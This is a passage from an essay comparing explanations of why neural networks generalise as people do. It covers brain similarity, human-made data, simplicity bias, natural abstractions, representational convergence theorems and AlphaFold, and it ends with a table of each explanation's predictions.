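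Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed the instructions, it still beat the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the choices, it beat them on two. When they replaced the instructions with one to always answer J, Centaur mostly went on predicting what people had chosen. Liu and Ding took this as a sign that it doesn't understand instructions. But the prompt also contained a record of a participant who didn't always press J, so a good predictor of that participant should have ignored the instruction. The other two tests are more informative, although Centaur did significantly better with the full prompt than in any of the tests.

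Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the training with fourteen smaller language models. They then kept the wording of the prompts but substituted placeholders for what participants saw and the feedback they got. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had gained from training and left them worse than chance. Earlier choices therefore can't account for the success of these models, which suggests the same is true of Centaur.

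Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone picks one slot machine 55 times, notices that the other now pays better, and picks that one 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a player following that rule would never switch. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a game of this kind and found that in some runs it never switched. Llama was worse at predicting people's choices but switched more reliably. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur played a different slot-machine game much as people do, earning a similar reward and exploring to a similar extent. Namazova and colleagues also tested that game and found that Centaur didn't reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left.

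Other critics object to calling Centaur a step towards a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur performs the same task in all 160 experiments, continuing a story about somebody taking part in a study. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that it lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. These objections matter less here because the human-made-data explanation only requires human data to make a model's answers more human, not to make the model think as people do.

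### Where the human data run out

Many rules can fit the same human-made examples and still give different answers in new cases. Oh and Gobet's results show this in practice. They concentrated on eight of their fourteen models, the largest of which has 23 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest. On new participants in familiar experiments, all eight scored between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 new experiments, they scored between 0.788 and 1.033, with the larger ones doing better. All fourteen models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on the new ones. The human data largely determined how well a model did on the experiments they covered, while results on unfamiliar experiments depended much more on the model.

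Zhang and colleagues' two networks learned from the same photographs and the same human labels, but one did far better on new images, so human-made data can't explain the difference. Such data can still explain where the human standard comes from and why a model trained on captions picks up distinctions that people care about.

### Counting settings instead of rules

The counting argument treats every rule as equally likely, but a network is more likely to learn some rules than others. Many settings of its weights may produce one rule while few or none produce another. If training picks more or less at random among the settings that fit the examples, it will usually arrive at a rule that many settings produce.

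In the earlier example of a character with three yes-or-no features, eight rules fit the five labels, and they split four to four on whether a barred 7 is a 7. Suppose the learner is a single unit with one weight for each feature, a whole number from −2 to 2. It adds up the weights of the features that are present and answers "7" if the total exceeds a threshold, which can be 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 settings of the weights and threshold, and 24 of them fit all five labels.

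| A character is a 7 if it has | Settings |
|---|---|
| a top stroke, a slanting stem and no bar | 9 |
| a top stroke and a slanting stem | 7 |
| at least two of the three features | 6 |
| a top stroke, and a slanting stem or a bar or both | 1 |
| a slanting stem, and a top stroke or a bar or both | 1 |
| any of the other three rules | 0 |

The barred 7 now counts as a 7 under 15 of the 24 settings, while the crossed T and the slanting cross each count as a 7 under only seven settings. A majority vote among the settings would therefore match most readers' answers. But the most common single rule rejects barred 7s, so a learner that stopped at one random setting would still have a good chance of disagreeing with readers.

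In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis did something similar with a small layered network that had seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven such inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a rule answers yes or no to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, a number with 39 digits. They set the weights at random many times and recorded which rule the network computed. Some rules came up far more often than others, and the common ones were simple, meaning that a computer could compress their list of 128 answers into a short description. A rule that always answers yes, for example, compresses to almost nothing.

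They explained this with a mathematical limit on how often a rule f can come up:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. With a = 1 and b = 0, a rule that takes 10 bits to describe has a probability of at most about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit rule at most about one in a million. There are far more complicated rules than simple ones, but each complicated rule is so improbable that the simple ones together can still have more of the total probability.

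Chris Mingard and colleagues tested in 2025 whether neural networks' preference for simple rules helps them generalise. They weakened this preference by changing the spread of the networks' starting weights. The altered networks still fitted their training examples but did worse on new inputs when the target rule was simple. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks succeed because they favour simple rules and because real data have simple structure. This is good evidence that inductive bias affects generalisation. It also shows that not all layered networks share this bias, because it depends on their starting weights.

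### Davis and the problem of noisy parity

The programmer Zack Davis gave a less technical version of this explanation in his 2024 essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*. The title ends with his name for deep neural networks, which he chose to make the point that training one is a kind of curve-fitting. A network with only slightly more adjustable numbers than examples tends to fit the examples with a complicated function that gives nonsense elsewhere. A network with many more generalises better again because, Davis argues, it can also express simpler functions that fit the same examples.

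One reader objected that networks generalise because their builders add restraints, and that a polynomial with seven billion terms would do badly. The first claim is doubtful, since Zhang and colleagues' network did nearly as well without two common restraints. But the polynomial is a fair example, because having many adjustable numbers produces simple rules only if most settings of those numbers give simple rules, as they seem to in ordinary networks.

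In a longer reply beneath the essay, a commenter asked what "simple" means and gave two problems that any definition should explain. One is noisy parity. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if a few positions, which the learner doesn't know, contain an odd number of ones. Otherwise it is 0, except that a small share of the answers are wrong. If the positions are 1, 3 and 9, the string 101000001 has three ones in them, so the answer is 1. A very short program can compute this, but as the problem grows, networks need an enormous amount of computation to learn it.

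The other problem is predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, the units in its chain. Scientists looked for rules for decades with limited success, and no short program for it is known, yet networks learned to do it. The commenter argued that nobody has a definition of complexity under which noisy parity is complicated and protein folding is simple, and that without such a definition, theory can't predict what a network will do on new inputs.

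One reply to this comment suggested that a short rule can still be hard to find among the many others that might have produced the same evidence. This seems right for parity. A learner that has found positions 1 and 3 but not 9 is right only half the time, the same as guessing, so it gets no sign that it is close. Gradient descent needs such signs. With three unknown positions out of 100, a computer could try all 161,700 combinations, but with ten there are about 17 trillion. Another commenter pointed out that a learner could solve the problem easily if it could change one digit at a time and see whether the answer changed, but a network has to learn from random examples.

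Proteins do give partial clues to their shape. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, related species that differ in one often differ in the other. A learner can infer a little about the shape from each such pair, even if it knows nothing about the rest.

Noisy parity is consistent with the limit that Valle-Pérez and colleagues derived, because the limit requires complicated rules to be rare but allows simple rules to be rare too. Knowing that a rule has a short description is therefore not enough to predict whether a network will learn it. The explanation would be circular if "simple" just meant "easy for this network to learn", so it needs a measure of simplicity that researchers can calculate before they train the network.

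Agreement with people also requires the same rules to be simple for both people and networks. ResNet-50 presumably relied on texture because texture was easier for it to use, while people looking at the same pictures rely on shape. A preference for simple rules could therefore explain both why networks generalise at all and why they sometimes generalise differently from us.

### The structure of the world

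People in different countries have separate words for cats and dogs, probably because cats resemble one another more than they resemble dogs. If so, a network that learns to predict pictures well should also distinguish cats from dogs, whatever its architecture.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, developed this idea in the early 2020s as the natural abstraction hypothesis. He starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. A sealed tank of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, but someone who wants to know how hard the gas will push on a piston an hour later needs only its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas. In symbols, if X is the full state of the gas, Y is something distant and f(X) is the summary, then

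P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Anyone who knows the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows the position of every molecule. Wentworth expects very different minds to settle on the same summaries, because ignoring them would lead to bad predictions and tracking every detail would waste effort.

The gas is a favourable example, because physicists can prove that the summary works. It's harder to say what the summary would be for a chair. In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that the theorems proved by then didn't establish the main claims of the hypothesis. A useful summary also depends on what someone wants to predict. A plant is a weed only because somebody doesn't want it there, so a learner would pick out weeds only if it had some reason to predict what gardeners do.

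### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as photographs and sentences, are converging on similar representations because the data come from the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, comparing the data to the shadows that prisoners in Plato's story see instead of real things.

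Huh and colleagues base their argument on how often things occur together. Suppose cats appear in 10 per cent of scenes, sofas in 10 per cent, and both in 4 per cent. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 1 per cent. The logarithm of the ratio, ln(4/1) = 1.39, measures how strongly they are associated. If captions mentioned every cat and every sofa, a learner that saw only the captions would arrive at the same 1.39 as one that saw only the pictures. Huh and colleagues showed that, under idealised conditions, certain common objectives lead a network to represent these quantities. However, real captions leave most things out, and words can express things that no picture shows.

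Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis using pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. They then counted how many picture-caption pairs were on both lists. More capable language models had greater overlap with the vision network, but even the best reached only about 16 per cent. With 1,000 pairs, unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent by chance, so the overlap is real, but it is small enough that Huh and colleagues left open whether it indicates strong convergence hidden by noise or weak convergence.

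Later work has supported part of the hypothesis. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the representations of one text model into those of another without training on matched examples, which would be impossible unless the two had much the same structure. But Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though different networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours.

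These comparisons are between networks, and van Bree (2024) points out in *When neural network representations converge* that Huh and colleagues didn't include brains. He contrasts their work with Chen and Bonner's finding that the features most networks share are also the ones best predicted from brain scans. Networks trained on one dataset might resemble each other only because they all reflect what happens to occur together in it. But brains don't learn from ImageNet, so van Bree suggests that networks and brains may both be constrained by the task itself.

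The explanation based on the structure of the world is hard to separate from the one based on human-made data. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so two networks may converge on what people pay attention to as well as on what exists. The world also contains more patterns than people use. An elephant's skin texture is as real as its outline, and so are the patterns Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs that people can't see. A pattern's existence explains why a learner could find it, but not why a network and a person would rely on the same one.

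### Theorems about hard tasks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to prove when two networks must become alike. They build on Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's argument that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other.

Their theorems concern networks in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then applies a nonlinear function to z. In the simplest case, the unit outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has a kink at z = 0. A unit is used if z falls on each side of the kink for some of the task's inputs and the next layer gives some weight to the unit's output. A unit without a kink could do everything an unused unit does.

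The difficulty of a task is m, the smallest number of units that any network of a given design needs to use in a layer to reach a certain accuracy. A task is hard if m is close to d, the total number of units in the layer. A network is minimal if its layers contain no redundant units, such as two units that do the same job.

Yamins and Nayebi also distinguish weak from strong alignment between networks. Two networks are weakly aligned if weighted sums of one network's activity in a layer reproduce the other's, the kind of match used in most comparisons between networks and brains. Strong alignment requires each unit in one network to match a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale.

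The first set of theorems shows that weak alignment can force strong alignment. If two networks are weakly aligned in two successive layers, at least a fraction m/d of the units in the earlier layer must match one to one, where d is the number of units in that layer and m is the number the task needs. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the task needs 80, at least 80 per cent must match.

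This is because weighted sums can't move a kink. Suppose two units in one network compute x and y, while two units in another compute x + y and x − y. Weighted sums can turn either pair into the other, so the networks are weakly aligned in this layer. But the first network's kinks lie along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, and the second's lie along the two diagonals. In the next layer, the first network's activity changes direction at places where the second's doesn't, and no weighted sum can remove that difference. So if the networks are also weakly aligned in the next layer, their kinks must be in the same places.

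The second set of theorems assumes weak alignment only in the final layer. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if the networks are minimal, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned too, except for a set of weights that random weights have zero probability of falling in. They call the process zippering because the proof works backwards one layer at a time.

Real networks match only approximately, and for them the guarantee is weaker. The share of units in layer r that match to an accuracy of at least θ is no less than

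1 − e²(L₁²L₂²…) / ((1 − θ)² d),

where e is the mismatch in the final layer and each L says how much the mismatch can grow as the proof steps back one layer. Take e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, 1,000 units and three steps. If every L is 2, at least 94 per cent of the units match. If every L is 3, the guarantee falls to 27 per cent, and with one more step it disappears. Yamins and Nayebi haven't yet calculated these constants for real networks, so we don't know how much the theorem guarantees in practice.

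### Why the theorems don't yet cover brains

Yamins and Nayebi say that convergence between networks and brains is "probably mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard tasks if their assumptions hold for brains, which nobody has shown. The theorems compare networks that go through corresponding steps and apply the same nonlinear function to their signals. They allow some differences in depth and width, and Yamins and Nayebi extend them to transformers. But the cortex has loops, many types of cell and signals that vary over time, and it may not be minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favoured minimal brains because they save energy, but a brain might equally keep spare cells to survive damage.

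The exceptions to zippering are negligible among random weights, but training doesn't produce random weights, so it could lead to these exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, and leave the question to future work.

Ordinary trained networks may not meet the conditions either. Chen and Bonner trained 20 copies of one small network on the same images with the same objective, changing only the random starting weights. Most of the components they found in one copy were missing from the others. If these networks had been minimal and their task hard enough to use nearly every unit, they should have had much more in common. The result is consistent with the theorems if the extra components do nothing for the task, but then the task uses fewer units and the theorems guarantee less of a match. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that real tasks use a fairly large share of a layer's units,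 and suggest testing this by removing units.

Some evidence supports the general idea that hard tasks make networks more alike. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that harder tasks made the activity of networks with loops more similar, even as their weights became more different.

Even if the theorems covered brains, they would only partly explain human agreement. They assume that two networks already produce matching results in the final layer across the task's inputs, and show what the earlier layers must then look like. They don't explain how a learner reaches those results from a limited set of labels. They also require both networks to solve the same task, and sorting photographs into 1,000 classes is only a small part of what human vision does.

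### Learning what no person can see

Protein structure is a useful test, because no one can look at a sequence of several hundred amino acids and see what shape it will fold into. The labels come from laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition give out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 got a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the laboratory methods.

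AlphaFold 2 therefore generalised to new proteins without matching any human judgement about them. Its architecture came largely from engineering and knowledge of proteins, and as Namazova and colleagues note, it doesn't simulate folding. Its success fits the idea that learners can find regularities because the regularities exist. Evolution left traces of a protein's shape in the sequences of its relatives, and a network with enough examples could use those traces.

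People contributed to this success by choosing which proteins to study, designing the network and deciding how to score it, but they couldn't have put the right answers into the data by agreeing on them. So generalisation doesn't require a human-like judge, and we don't need a resemblance to the brain to explain why a network can generalise at all. We might still need one to explain why a network groups chairs as people do, since no laws determine what counts as a chair in the way that the laws of chemistry determine a protein's shape.

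### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts about a model's agreement with people on new cases when only one thing changes.

| Explanation | A less brain-like architecture | Data that people had less part in making | A different objective | A harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain similarity | Agreement falls | Little change | Little change | No clear prediction |
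| Human-made data | Little change, if the model still fits its examples | Agreement falls | Agreement rises if the objective uses more of what people supplied, such as captions | Agreement rises only if the task needs more information from people |
| Simple rules | Agreement changes if different rules become simple for the network | Agreement changes if a different rule becomes the simplest that fits | Agreement changes if the objective favours a different rule | Agreement falls if the rule people use is too complicated for the network to find |
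| Structure of the world | Little change, if the model is capable enough | Little change, if the data show the same patterns | Little change, if the objective needs the same patterns | Models become more alike, and agree more with people if people use the same patterns |

Several of these explanations can be true together, because they can account for different parts of the same result. When a network labels a new photograph "dog", it may be relying on features that dogs share. People may have made those features easy to find by photographing dogs from the front and in focus, and the network may have learned them because they give a simpler rule than memorising each picture. The word "dog" comes from people in any case. A filter that tolerates small shifts, a design borrowed from the visual cortex, can also make the right rule simpler for the network, in which case brain similarity is part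 of the explanation too.

The explanations conflict only when someone claims that one of them accounts for most of the agreement between models and people. Changing a model's architecture should affect that agreement more than changing its training data if brain similarity is the main cause, and less if human-made data are. The effects of human-made data and the structure of the world are harder to separate, because people made nearly every large collection of photographs or text, and those collections also reflect the world's structure. One test would be to train the same network on pictures that nobody framed or selected, such as footage from cameras left running at random places, and see whether it still groups objects as people do.
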